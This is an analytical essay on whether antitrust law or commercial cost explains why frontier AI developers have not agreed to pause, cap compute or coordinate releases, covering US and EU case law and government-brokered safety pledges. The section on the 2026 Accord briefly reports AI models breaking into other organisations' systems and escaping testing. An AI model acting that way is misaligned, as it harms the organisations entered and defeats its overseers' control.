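# What AI Developers Have and Have Not Coordinated On, and What It Shows About Antitrust

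## Antitrust rules on agreements between rival companies

Frontier developers are companies that train AI models among the most capable available. They include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI (formerly xAI). They compete for the same customers, researchers and chips, but they also cooperate on some safety matters. They have signed pledges that governments arranged, shared information about security threats, and tested each other's models. There is no public record of an agreement among them to cap the computing power that goes into a model, pause training together or coordinate the timing of their releases.

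One common explanation for why AI developers have not agreed to slow down together is antitrust law, which protects competition between businesses (Europeans call it competition law). Anthropic has asked regulators to spell out what safety coordination they would permit. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (Felstead, 2025) argues that the mere prospect of an antitrust action may deter developers, even where their fears of breaking the law have little basis. Another explanation is that slowing down costs money, so companies might decline to do it together even if the law allowed it. Choosing between these explanations requires some knowledge of what the law forbids.

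Most of these companies are American, so this section starts with American law. The main antitrust statute is the Sherman Act of 1890. Section 1, the relevant part, outlaws every contract, combination or conspiracy "in restraint of trade". Read literally, that would ban most commerce, since almost any contract restrains somebody. The Supreme Court long ago limited the ban to unreasonable restraints, as the FTC (the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces antitrust law alongside the Justice Department) explains. A court therefore decides first whether separate companies made an agreement, and then whether that agreement restrains competition unreasonably. It considers remedies only if both are true.

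### The agreement requirement

A company that decides by itself to delay a model does not violate Section 1, however much its customers lose by the delay. Section 2 of the Act covers single companies, but only those that monopolise a market or try to. This makes practical sense because customers of a company that holds back alone can switch to a rival, and an agreement between the rivals removes that check. Even the subscribers who sued four AI companies in September 2026 over an alleged agreement to slow down do not object to any one company slowing by itself, according to *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Huamani, 2026).

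In a part of its charter known as the Assist Clause, OpenAI promises to "stop competing with and start assisting" a safety-conscious rival that comes close to building artificial general intelligence first. Felstead (2026), in *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations*, pointed out that OpenAI could decide alone to stop competing. Assisting the rival would require the rival's consent, which may make the arrangement an agreement to restrict output.

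Companies can also behave alike without agreeing to. The owners of two petrol stations on the same corner can see each other's prices and end up charging the same. Lawyers call this conscious parallelism, and it is lawful. The leading modern case is *Bell Atlantic Corp. v. Twombly* (Souter, 2007), a Supreme Court opinion about telephone companies. William Twombly and Lawrence Marcus sued on behalf of local telephone and internet subscribers. The defendants were four regional successors to the old AT&T monopoly, which allegedly held at least 90 percent of the local market in the 48 contiguous states. A 1996 statute had required them to open their networks to new competitors, and its supporters hoped that they would also compete in each other's territories. All four resisted the new competitors and stayed in their own territories. One chief executive reportedly said that competing in a neighboring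 territory might earn "a quick dollar" but would not be right.

The Court dismissed the case before the plaintiffs could collect evidence. Souter wrote that each company had its own reasons to resist newcomers, and that former monopolists who liked the old arrangement could be expected to keep to their old markets without anyone organising it. To get past this first stage, a complaint must contain enough facts to make an agreement plausible, though not necessarily probable. Later in the case, the plaintiffs need evidence that tends to exclude the possibility that the companies acted independently.

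To support a claim of conspiracy, a complaint can cite a written agreement or give details of who agreed with whom and when. The Twombly complaint named no specific time, place or person. Parallel conduct can also count if it is unusual enough. Both sides in Twombly accepted that a complex and unprecedented change in pricing, made by several competitors at the same moment and for no other visible reason, would support an inference of conspiracy. Membership of the same trade association would not, which should somewhat reassure AI companies that sit on the same industry bodies. The line remains unclear, however. The law firm Faegre Drinker observed in 2007 that federal courts had struggled to define what proves an agreement in such cases.

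Companies that slow down in parallel are in a weaker legal position than companies that race in parallel. The trial judge in Twombly, with whom the Supreme Court agreed, stressed that the plaintiffs had not shown the telephone companies acting against their own economic interests. Racing is easy to explain, because every developer gains by shipping first. A developer that holds back a finished model gives up revenue to rivals that may not follow, and if four developers did so in the same week, a judge would expect an explanation. They might have a good one, such as a security flaw common to all of them or a fear of liability that each felt separately.

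Even a weak case can be expensive to defend. If a complaint survives the first stage, the plaintiffs may demand internal documents and testimony in a process called discovery. Souter cited an estimate that discovery can account for as much as 90 percent of litigation costs when the parties use it actively, and worried that the expense pushes defendants to settle even "anemic cases". For a company's lawyers, the legal risk of a form of coordination therefore includes both the chance of a suit or enforcement action and its cost, even if the company would eventually win.

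### Per se condemnation and the rule of reason

A court that finds an agreement must decide how closely to examine it. Some agreements, such as price fixing, bid rigging and the division of markets, are illegal per se, which means that the court condemns them without considering their benefits. For most others, the court applies the rule of reason and weighs the harms to competition against the benefits to it.

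An output restriction, an agreement between competitors to make, develop or sell less than they otherwise would, is ordinarily illegal per se. The standard authority is *NCAA v. Board of Regents*, a 1984 Supreme Court decision. The National Collegiate Athletic Association, which runs American college sport, had capped the number of football games on television and limited each college to six appearances in two years. When a group of leading football colleges negotiated a more generous contract with another network, the association threatened to discipline any college that took part, and the universities of Oklahoma and Georgia sued.

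Justice Stevens, writing for the majority, called limits on price and output the "paradigmatic" restraints that the Sherman Act was meant to prohibit. He still applied the rule of reason, because teams cannot sell a contest at all unless they agree on the rules. The Court ruled against the NCAA. The trial court had found that colleges would televise many more games in a free market and that the cap raised the price networks paid. The NCAA argued that it lacked the market power to do harm, but Stevens answered that a naked limit on output needs a competitive justification whether or not anyone has proved market power. He also rejected the argument that the cap protected ticket sales at the stadium, because it treated competition itself as the problem, a defence the Court had already ruled out in *Professional Engineers* (1978).

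AI developers could take some encouragement from Stevens's acceptance that colleges had to agree on certain restraints, such as not paying their athletes, because a college that adopted them alone might soon be unable to compete effectively on the field. Advocates of a joint pause (an agreement by several developers to stop training or releasing certain models for a time) make much the same argument about a developer that stops alone. But according to the Court, the colleges' rules gave fans a kind of football they could not otherwise have watched, while a pause keeps a product away from people who want it. Developers would have to argue that safe AI is a distinct product that only common restraint can bring to market, which is hard to argue about a model they are withholding.

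Rival companies also can't count on a worthy purpose to earn them more lenient treatment. In the later *Alston* case, the Supreme Court did not accept Justice Stevens's earlier praise of amateur sport as a defence of limits on what colleges could give athletes. The Federalist Society's summary of the ruling says that nothing about college sport was unique enough to change the ordinary antitrust analysis.

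### Who can sue, and for how much

The Sherman Act is both a criminal and a civil statute. A company faces fines of up to $100 million, and an individual faces up to $1 million and ten years in prison. The maximum fine can rise to twice the gain or loss from the offence. In practice, the government reserves criminal prosecution for "naked" or per se restraints, according to the Justice Department's *Antitrust Statutes*, an archived guide for federal prosecutors. A safety pause that its members announced publicly would be an unusual target for prosecution, though the statute does not rule it out.

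Private lawsuits are the more likely problem. Under the U.S. Code's *Suits by persons injured* (2024), anyone whose business or property suffers from an antitrust violation can recover three times the damage, known as treble damages, plus legal costs and a reasonable attorney's fee. Individual customers rarely lose enough to justify a lawsuit, so their lawyers ask the court to allow a class action, in which a few named plaintiffs represent everyone in the same position. Suppose that ten million people pay $20 a month for a chatbot, and that an unlawful agreement makes the service worth 5 percent less to them for a year. Each person would lose $12 and the class would lose $120 million, so the award would be $360 million, plus costs and fees. Proving the 5 percent would be hard, because the plaintiffs would have to show which models would have appeared without the agreement and what they would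 have been worth.

State attorneys general can also sue on behalf of their residents and recover triple damages, under the provisions in govinfo's *Title 15—Commerce and Trade*. Most states have their own antitrust statutes as well. Private and state plaintiffs have four years to bring a federal damages claim. Because both can sue, a friendly administration in Washington can't fully protect companies from lawsuits. Review letters and existing statutes give some protection, but as Felstead noted of agency guidance, private plaintiffs can still sue, and the next administration may disagree.

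### Forms of coordination by legal risk

The precedents are about telephones and football, so ranking types of AI coordination by antitrust risk takes some judgement. The ranking below runs from least to most risky.

| Form of coordination | Is there an agreement? | Likely treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Parallel action | No, if each company decides for itself | Outside Section 1 |
| Publishing research | No | Outside Section 1 |
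| Sharing security threats | Usually | Rule of reason, with an exemption for some cyber threats |
| Joint testing | Yes | Rule of reason |
| Common standards | Yes | Rule of reason, unless the standard works as a limit on output |
| Exchanging release plans | Sometimes; the exchange can be evidence of one | Rule of reason, with a danger that a court infers an output agreement |
| Limiting output | Yes | Ordinarily per se illegal |

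Parallel action is at the bottom because it involves no agreement, which every Section 1 case requires, though a simultaneous slowdown would attract more suspicion than the table suggests. Publishing research is one-way and open to everyone, including outsiders who might use it to compete. It raises antitrust concerns only if the publication signals future conduct, for instance that the company will hold back if its rivals do.

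When companies share information about security threats, they start to deal with each other directly. But the information concerns software flaws and methods of attack, and reveals little about a rival's prices or plans. In 2015, Congress also exempted exchanges about cybersecurity threats from antitrust law. An article in ProMarket, an online publication on competition policy, still warned that an alliance of large technology companies for sharing sensitive security information itself risks violating Section 1. That warning looks overstated if the companies exchange only threat information, and is strongest if they start discussing products.

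Joint testing needs closer contact. Felstead thought it unlikely to raise serious concerns, and expected most safety collaboration to survive the rule of reason if challenged. The risk rises when a company tests a rival's unreleased model, because the tester may learn what the rival plans to release and roughly when. Common standards come next because they commit companies to future behaviour, whereas a test only produces information. The risk of a standard depends largely on what it covers. Developers can agree on how to measure whether a model can help someone build a weapon and still each decide how to act on the result. But an agreement that nobody will release a model above a certain score is an agreement to limit output, even if the developers call it a standard.

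Release plans are riskier to share because they are commercially sensitive in themselves. A developer that knows its rival will release nothing before spring can slow its own work until then, even if neither has promised anything. Felstead listed projected release dates and pricing plans among the material that could enable tacit coordination, even in a collaboration about safety.

Agreements to limit output carry the most antitrust risk. These would include a joint pause and probably a compute cap, which limits the computing power each company may use to train a model. The legal risk of a pause depends on how it is arranged, even though the same models could stay unreleased for the same number of months under each arrangement. Felstead examined four versions of a pause that the researchers Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett had proposed for models that fail tests for dangerous capabilities. If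 public pressure alone leads each developer to stop, there is little antitrust concern. If the developers sign a contract to stop, they risk per se condemnation. If each one separately promises a common outside auditor to stop whenever anyone's model fails, the arrangement may still work like an output restriction, but an independent auditor and objective tests would give the developers an argument for the rule of reason. If a law compels them to stop, they do not violate antitrust law by obeying it.

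The middle of the scale is less settled than it used to be. In December 2024, the Justice Department and the FTC withdrew guidelines that had explained since 2000 how they would judge collaborations between competitors. Felstead expects that testing and incident sharing would survive a challenge, which is a reasonable reading of the law, but a cautious company lawyer can no longer cite the guidelines to support that view.

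The equivalent EU rule is Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union. It covers agreements and also "concerted practices", in which companies knowingly coordinate without reaching an agreement. Its list of forbidden conduct expressly includes limiting technical development. An agreement can be exempt if it promotes technical or economic progress, gives consumers a fair share of the benefit, restricts competition no more than necessary and leaves real competition in place. EU rules treat joint research favorably for that reason. A joint pause would be harder to justify, because its members would have to show that holding back technical development promoted progress.

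The agreements with the highest legal risk are mostly also the ones that would most reduce a developer's revenue and its lead over rivals. Their absence alone therefore doesn't show that antitrust law stopped them, because it would be equally likely if company lawyers had vetoed them or if nobody in charge had wanted them.

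## How the record can separate legal risk from commercial cost

The two explanations differ on whether developers would agree to slow down together if the agreement carried no legal risk. If the antitrust explanation is right, at least some would. If the cost explanation is right, they would still refuse, because they would lose revenue, secrecy or their lead over rivals. Felstead (2026) takes the legal obstacle seriously, writing in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* that Anthropic's lawyers may have good reason to advise against a coordinated pause, even if the companies found a way to verify it. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the industry's request for an antitrust exemption "a ruse".

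Nobody can suspend the Sherman Act to test its effect, but developers have had chances to accept or refuse many other kinds of coordination and restraint, and their choices are evidence of whether legal risk or commercial cost stops them. If antitrust law stops them, they should avoid legally risky coordination even when it would make them money. They should often accept lawful restraint that costs them money, because this explanation assumes they are willing to pay for safety. They should also coordinate more when the law becomes more permissive. If commercial cost stops them, they should take legal risks for profitable coordination, rarely accept costly restraint even when it is lawful, and behave much the same when the law changes.

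### The four-cell grid

Sorting episodes by legal risk and commercial cost gives four cells.

| | Low commercial cost, or a gain | High commercial cost |
|---|---|---|
| Low legal risk | Example: sharing news of cyberattacks. Both explanations predict that it is common. | Example: delaying a finished model alone. Antitrust predicts that it is common, cost that it is rare. |
| High legal risk | Example: exchanging release plans to avoid a clash. Antitrust predicts that it is rare, cost that it is common. | Example: a joint pause. Both explanations predict that it is rare. |

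Only the top-right and bottom-left cells contain separating cases, in which either legal risk or commercial cost is high and the other is low. A possible example from the bottom left is Project Glasswing, the security alliance that ProMarket warned about. Its 40 members can use an advanced model that outsiders can't. A court might see this as a concerted refusal to deal, in which companies jointly shut out their competitors. Members gain from taking part, so if the legal risk is high, their participation is evidence against the antitrust explanation.

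A joint pause is in the bottom-right cell, where both explanations predict that developers will refuse. In 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with catastrophic risks, asked all developers to pause large training runs for six months, and none did. Even Felstead, who stresses the legal obstacle, said the pause failed because no developer could be confident that the others would follow.

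A joint pause may not belong among the costly steps. Companies usually restrict output together because they profit by charging more for what they still sell. FTC chair Andrew Ferguson seemed to be making a similar point in September 2026 when he said that companies asking for both new regulation and an antitrust exemption were asking for protection from challengers, according to Godoy's *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions* (2026). The administration later described the request as "moat-digging", according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*.

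If a slowdown pact would enrich the companies, it belongs in the bottom-left cell, and its absence is evidence that antitrust law works. A critic can't consistently argue both that the pact would be a profitable cartel and that the companies have avoided it because it would cost them money.

A full pause would probably still be costly. A cartel needs to control most of the supply, and developers in China, or those who publish models for anyone to download, could win customers while its members paused. Investors have also paid for rapid growth. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* estimated that roughly 40 percent of the stock market is tied to AI. A mild slowdown that included every serious competitor could cost much less, and might even be profitable.

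### Placing an episode before looking at its outcome

Each step should be placed on this grid based on what an informed outsider could have known before the company chose whether to take it. Otherwise, after a company refuses a step, an observer who favours the cost explanation can assume that the step was expensive, and one who favours the antitrust explanation can assume that it was legally risky.

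Assessing legal risk means looking at the form of the arrangement and the law at the time, starting from the ranking in the previous section. Form matters because two versions of the same idea may belong in different cells, such as a pause by contract and a pause by statute. The date matters because the agencies withdrew their collaboration guidelines in December 2024.

Commercial cost is the revenue, lead or secrecy that the company would give up if every participant kept its word, minus whatever it would gain. The risk that a rival cheats is better treated separately, as a problem of trust. A delay should count as a commercial cost only if there is some sign that time mattered, such as a finished model with customers waiting. Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019) pointed out in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* that going first is not always an advantage, because a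 later entrant can borrow from the leader's research, learn what customers want and wait for regulation to settle.

The list of episodes must include refusals as well as agreements, or companies will look more cooperative than they are. A refusal should count only if somebody made a reasonably concrete proposal, since the list of agreements that nobody has thought of is endless. A package of pledges may need splitting, because a promise to test models and a promise to withhold them differ on both scales. If fair-minded people would still disagree about which cell an episode belongs in, it deserves little weight.

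### The likelihood ratio

Some separating cases are more informative than others. The likelihood ratio measures how strongly an outcome favours one explanation over another. It is the probability of the outcome if the first explanation is true, divided by its probability if the second is true. Multiplying someone's prior odds on the first explanation by this ratio gives the odds they should hold after seeing the outcome.

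Suppose, for illustration, that developers would turn down a joint pause with probability 0.9 whether cost or antitrust is what stops them. The likelihood ratio is then 0.9 / 0.9 = 1, so even ten refusals would not change the odds between the two explanations.

Suppose a developer refuses to take a step that is lawful but costly, and this refusal has probability 0.8 under the cost explanation and 0.3 under the antitrust explanation. The ratio is 0.8 / 0.3, or about 2.7, so someone who began with even odds should now give the cost explanation a probability of about 73 percent. If the developer had taken the step, the ratio would have been 0.2 / 0.7, and the probability of the cost explanation would have fallen to about 22 percent.

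These results are sensitive to the inputs. If the refusal had probability 0.6 under the antitrust explanation instead of 0.3, it would raise the cost explanation from even odds to only 57 percent. With the original numbers, someone who started at 20 percent for the cost explanation would end at 40 percent and still favor the antitrust explanation. Two refusals with the original likelihood ratio would raise the cost explanation from even odds to 88 percent, but only if they were independent. Two refusals by one company on the advice of the same legal department are closer to a single piece of evidence.

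Nobody can measure these probabilities. Fairfield and Charman (2017), in *Explicit Bayesian Analysis for Process Tracing*, applied this reasoning to political science case studies and conceded that researchers can't specify the probabilities unambiguously. They valued it partly for showing exactly where scholars disagree. Two people who argue about whether a refusal "proves" that companies put profit first may find that they disagree only about whether a probability should be 0.3 or 0.6. Bennett (2022), in *A Seminal Achievement*, reported a colleague's remark that the method makes visible the judgments researchers have to make anyway.

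### Collective action and other explanations

A company may sincerely want everyone to slow down and still refuse to go first. This is a serious weakness in the prediction that developers kept from coordinating only by antitrust would often accept costly restraint alone. Askell and colleagues, who all worked at OpenAI at the time, described a collective action problem in which every company would be better off if all invested enough in safety, but each believes it is in its own interest to cut that investment and move faster.

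The argument starts from a company that would develop carefully if it had no competitors. Careful development takes time and money, and time is more valuable in a race. If one company cuts its spending on safety to get ahead, the others have a reason to cut theirs. They may all end up in roughly the same positions as before, but with more dangerous products. Price wars have the same structure, but antitrust law protects them because they are good for customers, whereas a race to cut safety can be bad for both customers and companies.

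Askell and colleagues reduced each company's choice to four payoffs. It receives *a* if both companies cooperate, *b* if it cooperates and its rival defects, *c* if it defects and its rival cooperates, and *d* if both defect. If *p* is its estimate of the probability that the rival will cooperate, it should cooperate when

*p* × *a* + (1 − *p*) × *b* > *p* × *c* + (1 − *p*) × *d*.

A company has more reason to cooperate when it trusts its rival more (*p*), gains more from mutual restraint (*a*), loses less if the rival betrays it (*b* closer to zero), profits less from betraying the rival (*c*), or expects a worse outcome from an all-out race (*d*). Suppose that *a* is 10, *b* is −6, *c* is 8 and *d* is 0. The company should cooperate only if it is more than 75 percent confident that its rival will too. If *c* rises to 12, no amount of confidence is enough, because the company gains more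 by cheating a trustworthy rival than by cooperating with it. Real companies can cooperate by degrees and deal with each other repeatedly, and Askell and colleagues thought that a single-round table like this one tends to be too pessimistic.

*Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) quotes an exchange at the World Economic Forum in January 2026. Asked whether he would advocate a pause if every competitor would also pause, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said, "I think so." Dario Amodei of Anthropic agreed that this would be better, but said it was "very hard to have an enforceable agreement".

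If that is sincere, a refusal to slow down is by itself weak evidence about the effect of antitrust. The probability of a refusal under the antitrust explanation might be 0.7 instead of 0.3, which would cut the ratio from 2.7 to about 1.1. Lobbying for a law that limits every developer is a better test because it is lawful, potentially costly, and doesn't put a company at a disadvantage to rivals the law also covers.

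Antitrust law can also contribute to distrust. A pause is more likely to hold if its members make firm commitments, notify each other of problems, verify compliance and punish defectors. Felstead observed that these features also help a plaintiff prove that an agreement exists and what its terms are. When a developer declines to pause because it can't trust its rivals, antitrust law may therefore be an indirect cause.

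Restraint doesn't always need a contract, however. Fudenberg and Koh's *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) models two profit-seeking firms that continuously choose how fast to develop while safety research advances at a steady rate. When the more capable firm gets ahead of safety research, both firms risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits. If each firm responds only to the current state of capabilities and safety, racing is the only stable outcome when the risk is low, and pacing (slowing the rate of improvement without halting it) is the only one when the risk is high. Either can be stable in between. The firms reach no agreement, and each responds to what it can see the other doing, which resembles the parallel conduct that Section 1 permits.

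So antitrust law need not prevent pacing if developers see the danger to their own profits as high enough. In the model, pacing is harder when firms can hide new capabilities for a while, because a firm that cheats can build a larger lead before its rival reacts. Actual developers keep unreleased AI models, and telling each other about them would bring back some of the legal risk. The model also has only two firms, both of which know how the risk grows.

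Fear of Chinese rivals is another possible explanation. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) quotes the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, as saying, "We can't pause. You can't, because the Chinese won't pause." Losing customers to a Chinese developer is a commercial cost, but national security is a separate concern. A developer worried about national security should reject a purely American pause even if Congress exempted the pause from antitrust law, accept one that verifiably included China, and have no objection to joint testing that slows nobody down.

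Developers may also have doubted that a pause would be useful. A company that thinks its models are safe, or that researchers would learn little during a six-month pause, has no reason to stop even when stopping is legal and free. This explanation fits the years before 2026 better than the months after executives began calling for a slower pace.

The figure of 73 percent assumed that antitrust and cost were the only possible explanations. Suppose distrust is a third, all three start out equally likely, and distrust also gives the refusal a probability of 0.8. Antitrust then falls from 33 percent to 16 percent, but cost rises only to 42 percent, the same as distrust. Evidence against the antitrust explanation is therefore not necessarily evidence that companies were protecting their revenue.

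### Mixed causes, secrecy and exaggerated fear

Legal risk and commercial cost may both affect the same decision. Suppose a pause would cost a company 8 units in lost business and 5 in expected legal trouble. If the company values the benefits at 10, it refuses, but it would go ahead if either obstacle were removed. If it values the benefits at 6, only removing the commercial cost would change its mind. If it values them at 4, either obstacle alone is enough to stop it, so removing just one would change nothing. So if companies still don't pause after the law relaxes, the law was not the only obstacle, but it might still have stopped them if pausing had cost them little business.

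Secrecy weakens the evidence most in the bottom-left cell, because companies have good reason to hide coordination that is both profitable and legally risky. Suppose such coordination has a probability of 0.6 under the cost explanation and 0.1 under the antitrust explanation. If outsiders always found out about it, a record showing no coordination would be 0.9 / 0.4, or 2.25, times as likely under the antitrust explanation as under the cost explanation. If they found out only a third of the time, it would be about 1.2 times as likely.

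The public record is sparse even for lawful cooperation. Felstead found very few public details about how members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for AI safety, share information. The record may become even sparser, because any competent lawyer would now advise executives to say less. The subscribers who sued four developers in September 2026 built their complaint from the companies' public statements, as Stan reported in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (2026).

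Companies rarely publish their legal advice, so outsiders must rely on what executives say about it. Those statements are weak evidence, because a company that doesn't want to slow down can blame the law without consequence, and one that wants an antitrust exemption has a reason to exaggerate the legal risk.

A company's decision also depends on the risk it perceives, which may exceed the actual risk. Felstead noted that the Justice Department and the FTC once acknowledged that companies could be deterred from useful collaboration if they saw antitrust law as hostile. Expert opinion only partly reassures a cautious company. For *AI & Antitrust* (2026), the U.S. Chamber of Commerce asked antitrust specialists how the law should treat an agreement to slow the rollout of new capabilities for safety. Most opposed a formal exemption, and several thought existing law could handle such agreements,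 but the most common view was that guidance from the agencies would help. One doubted that the law allows courts to weigh safety benefits against harm to competition.

Allowing for perceived legal risk makes the antitrust explanation more realistic but also harder to refute, because its defenders can attribute any refusal to excessive caution. Checking whether a company's caution is consistent partly solves this problem. A company that declines joint testing for fear of a lawsuit should be at least as wary of telling rivals its release dates. If it is cautious only about steps that would cost it money, fear of antitrust law poorly explains its refusals.

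## Commitments brokered by governments

Companies that worry about antitrust law should worry least when a government invites them to agree. Since 2023, rival AI developers have openly signed five sets of safety commitments that governments or the European Commission arranged, sometimes with officials present. If legal caution was the main obstacle to more demanding commitments, these were good occasions to make them, but none of the five includes a compute cap, a joint pause or a shared release schedule.

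### What the companies promised

In July 2023 the Biden White House announced voluntary commitments from Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Each company made the same eight promises. It would have its own staff and outsiders search its models for dangers before release (red-teaming), and share information about risks with governments and other companies. It would protect its unreleased model weights, the learned numbers a thief would need to copy a model, and encourage outsiders to report flaws. It would develop watermarks or similar tools so people can recognise AI-generated sound and images, and publish reports on its models' abilities and limits. It would also prioritise research on social risks such as bias, and build AI that helps with problems such as cancer and climate change.

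Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability AI made the same promises that September, and Apple followed in July 2024. The promises had no deadline and no penalty. The promises about particular models applied only to models more powerful than any then on the market, so companies could sign without changing the products they already sold. The leading developers were already doing much of what they promised. OpenAI had hired outside experts to red-team GPT-4 before releasing it in March 2023, and companies already had their own reasons to protect their trade secrets.

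The Frontier AI Safety Commitments of May 2024 went further. Sixteen companies signed them at a summit in Seoul hosted by the British and South Korean governments. They included Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, xAI (now SpaceXAI), Mistral AI of France, Samsung of South Korea and Zhipu AI of China. Four more companies joined later. Each signatory promised to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in France in February 2025. The framework had to define the threshold at which a model's severe risks would become intolerable and explain what the company would do if a model reached it. If nothing could bring the risk back below that threshold, the company would not develop or deploy the model.

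That promise could be very expensive if taken literally, but each company sets its own threshold and judges for itself whether a model has crossed it. One developer could stop while another carried on with an equally dangerous model, and neither would have broken its word. There was also no penalty for missing the deadline. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, counted twelve companies with published frameworks in 2025, out of twenty signers. xAI had only a draft by the February deadline.

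The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which the European Commission published in July 2025, is the only one of the five backed by a law. The AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to document them and respect copyright. Developers of the most powerful models must also assess and reduce "systemic risk", which the Act presumes in any model trained with more than 10²⁵ computing operations. This threshold does not limit how large a model may be. Following the code is one way for companies to show that they comply with the Act.

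Companies that sign its safety chapter promise to send the Commission's AI Office a report on each such model by the time they release the model, and usually to let independent outsiders evaluate it. They must report serious incidents within 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm. They promise not to proceed with a model whose risks fail the company's own criteria. The Act's duties for new models began on 2 August 2025, and the Act set 2 August 2026 as the date from which the Commission could fine developers up to 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission can't fine a company just for refusing to sign, but a company that refuses has to prove its compliance another way.

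Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI signed the whole code. Meta refused to sign, and its head of global affairs, Joel Kaplan, said the code created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the Act. xAI signed only the safety chapter and called other parts of the code "profoundly detrimental to innovation".

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence is much looser. President Trump signed it on 29 September 2026 with executives from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and the chipmaker Nvidia, after a month in which the heads of several developers had endorsed a slower pace. The name comes from the term that Trump now prefers to "artificial intelligence". According to Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, companies that train and deploy frontier models should establish four layers of control:

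1. Internal controls monitor a model's abilities and alignment during training and deployment, including cyber, biological and chemical risks, and keep it from hacking other systems.
2. An internal team checks that those controls work and that someone fixes the problems they reveal.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses the controls.
4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from all of these people and makes sure the company acts on them.

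The clause about hacking came after Anthropic disclosed four cases in which its Claude models had entered other organisations' systems without permission, and OpenAI and Meta reported similar escapes from testing. The six companies also agreed to meet regularly to set standards and best practices for AI safety. The Accord sets no deadline for the audits and creates no new legal duties, though Trump called it "morally binding". Its text allows for later legislation, and Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* (2026) reported that the White House was considering whether to make the framework binding.

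On 9 November 2026, six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. The signers promised outside testing "where appropriate" and promised to share alerts about serious incidents. The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026) noted that the call has no deadlines or common risk limits. Google, Meta, the United States and China did not sign.

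| | White House, 2023 | Seoul, 2024 | EU code, 2025 | Accord, 2026 | Paris Call, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Testing | Internal and external red-teaming | Risk assessment before release | Evaluation of the most powerful models, usually by outsiders too | Internal monitoring and outside audits | Outside testing "where appropriate" |
| Security | Protection of unreleased weights | Protection of unreleased weights | Protection of weights against defined threats | Controls against models hacking other systems | No specific measure reported |
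| Disclosure | Public reports on abilities and limits | Public safety framework | Reports to the AI Office on models and incidents | Reports to the company's board | Shared alerts about serious incidents |
| Compute | Absent | Absent | Records of training compute, but no cap | Absent | Absent |
| Pauses | Absent | Each company stops at its own threshold | Each company stops if a model fails its own criteria | Absent | Absent |
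| Release timing | Absent | Absent | Report due by release, but no shared timing | Absent | Absent |
| Deadline | None | February 2025 | Set by the AI Act | None | None |
| Penalty | None | None | Fines under the AI Act | None | None reported |

### Whether the companies kept their promises

The best evidence on compliance concerns the 2023 commitments. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored all 16 signers on their public disclosures, using a detailed rubric based on the eight promises. The average score was 53 percent, and OpenAI scored highest at 83 percent. Companies did worst on protecting model weights, where the average was 17 percent and 11 of the 16 scored zero.

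These scores measure disclosure, so they probably understate what the companies did. A developer has strong commercial reasons to protect its weights and good security reasons not to describe its defences in public. Some signers, such as Adobe and Salesforce, also weren't building frontier models, so some of the commitments hardly applied to them.

Even so, the gaps count against the view that antitrust law is the main obstacle to restraint. A company can publish a report on its own model without a rival's cooperation, and no plaintiff could call the report a conspiracy. If companies often neglected promises that were lawful and fairly easy to keep, then minor burdens or inattention were enough to stop them.

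Nobody appears to have published a comparable scorecard for the 2026 Accord. Two months would be early for one, and compliance would be hard to score because the Accord's auditors report to the board and not to the public. A company could follow all four layers or ignore the fourth, and outsiders might not be able to tell. On the day of the signing, as Basu (2026) recounted in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, the New York Times reported that OpenAI executives had dismissed safety concerns from inside the company months before its models started breaking into other organisations' systems. This happened before the Accord, so it was not a breach, but it suggests that internal controls achieve little unless somebody with authority acts on the findings.

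### What a government sponsor changes in antitrust law

Encouragement from officials does not make an unlawful agreement lawful. The standard authority is the Supreme Court's 1940 decision in *United States v. Socony-Vacuum Oil Co.* During the Depression, a glut of oil drove down gasoline prices, and the Roosevelt administration wanted the industry to stabilise them under a new recovery statute. Harold Ickes, the Secretary of the Interior, wrote to an industry leader asking for help. In 1935 the major oil companies in the Midwest began buying surplus gasoline from small refiners, who would otherwise have sold it cheaply. Each major company took responsibility for one or more of these refiners, known as its "dancing partners". That May the Supreme Court struck down a central part of the recovery statute, but the companies kept buying.

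The government then prosecuted the companies, which argued that officials had known about the programme and approved of it. Justice Douglas wrote for the majority that even if officials had knowingly tolerated the buying, "no immunity would have thereby been obtained". Congress had set a procedure for getting immunity, and the companies had not used it. The Court restored their convictions.

A president does not protect AI developers from lawsuits by calling their agreement morally binding. He could tell the Justice Department not to pursue them, and a company that relied on an explicit official assurance might have a defence to criminal charges. But private plaintiffs and state attorneys general could still sue. Anyone suing over the Accord could show that there was an agreement by attaching a copy, whereas the subscribers in Twombly lost because they couldn't plausibly allege one. Plaintiffs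 would still have to show that the Accord restrains competition unreasonably, which would be difficult when the signers have promised audits, and much easier if they had promised to withhold models.

A company that obeys a binding law, by contrast, isn't agreeing to anything with its rivals. In *Fisher v. City of Berkeley* (1986), the Supreme Court rejected landlords' argument that a city's rent controls amounted to price fixing. The Court reasoned that the city had imposed the limits by itself, and that landlords did not become conspirators by obeying them.

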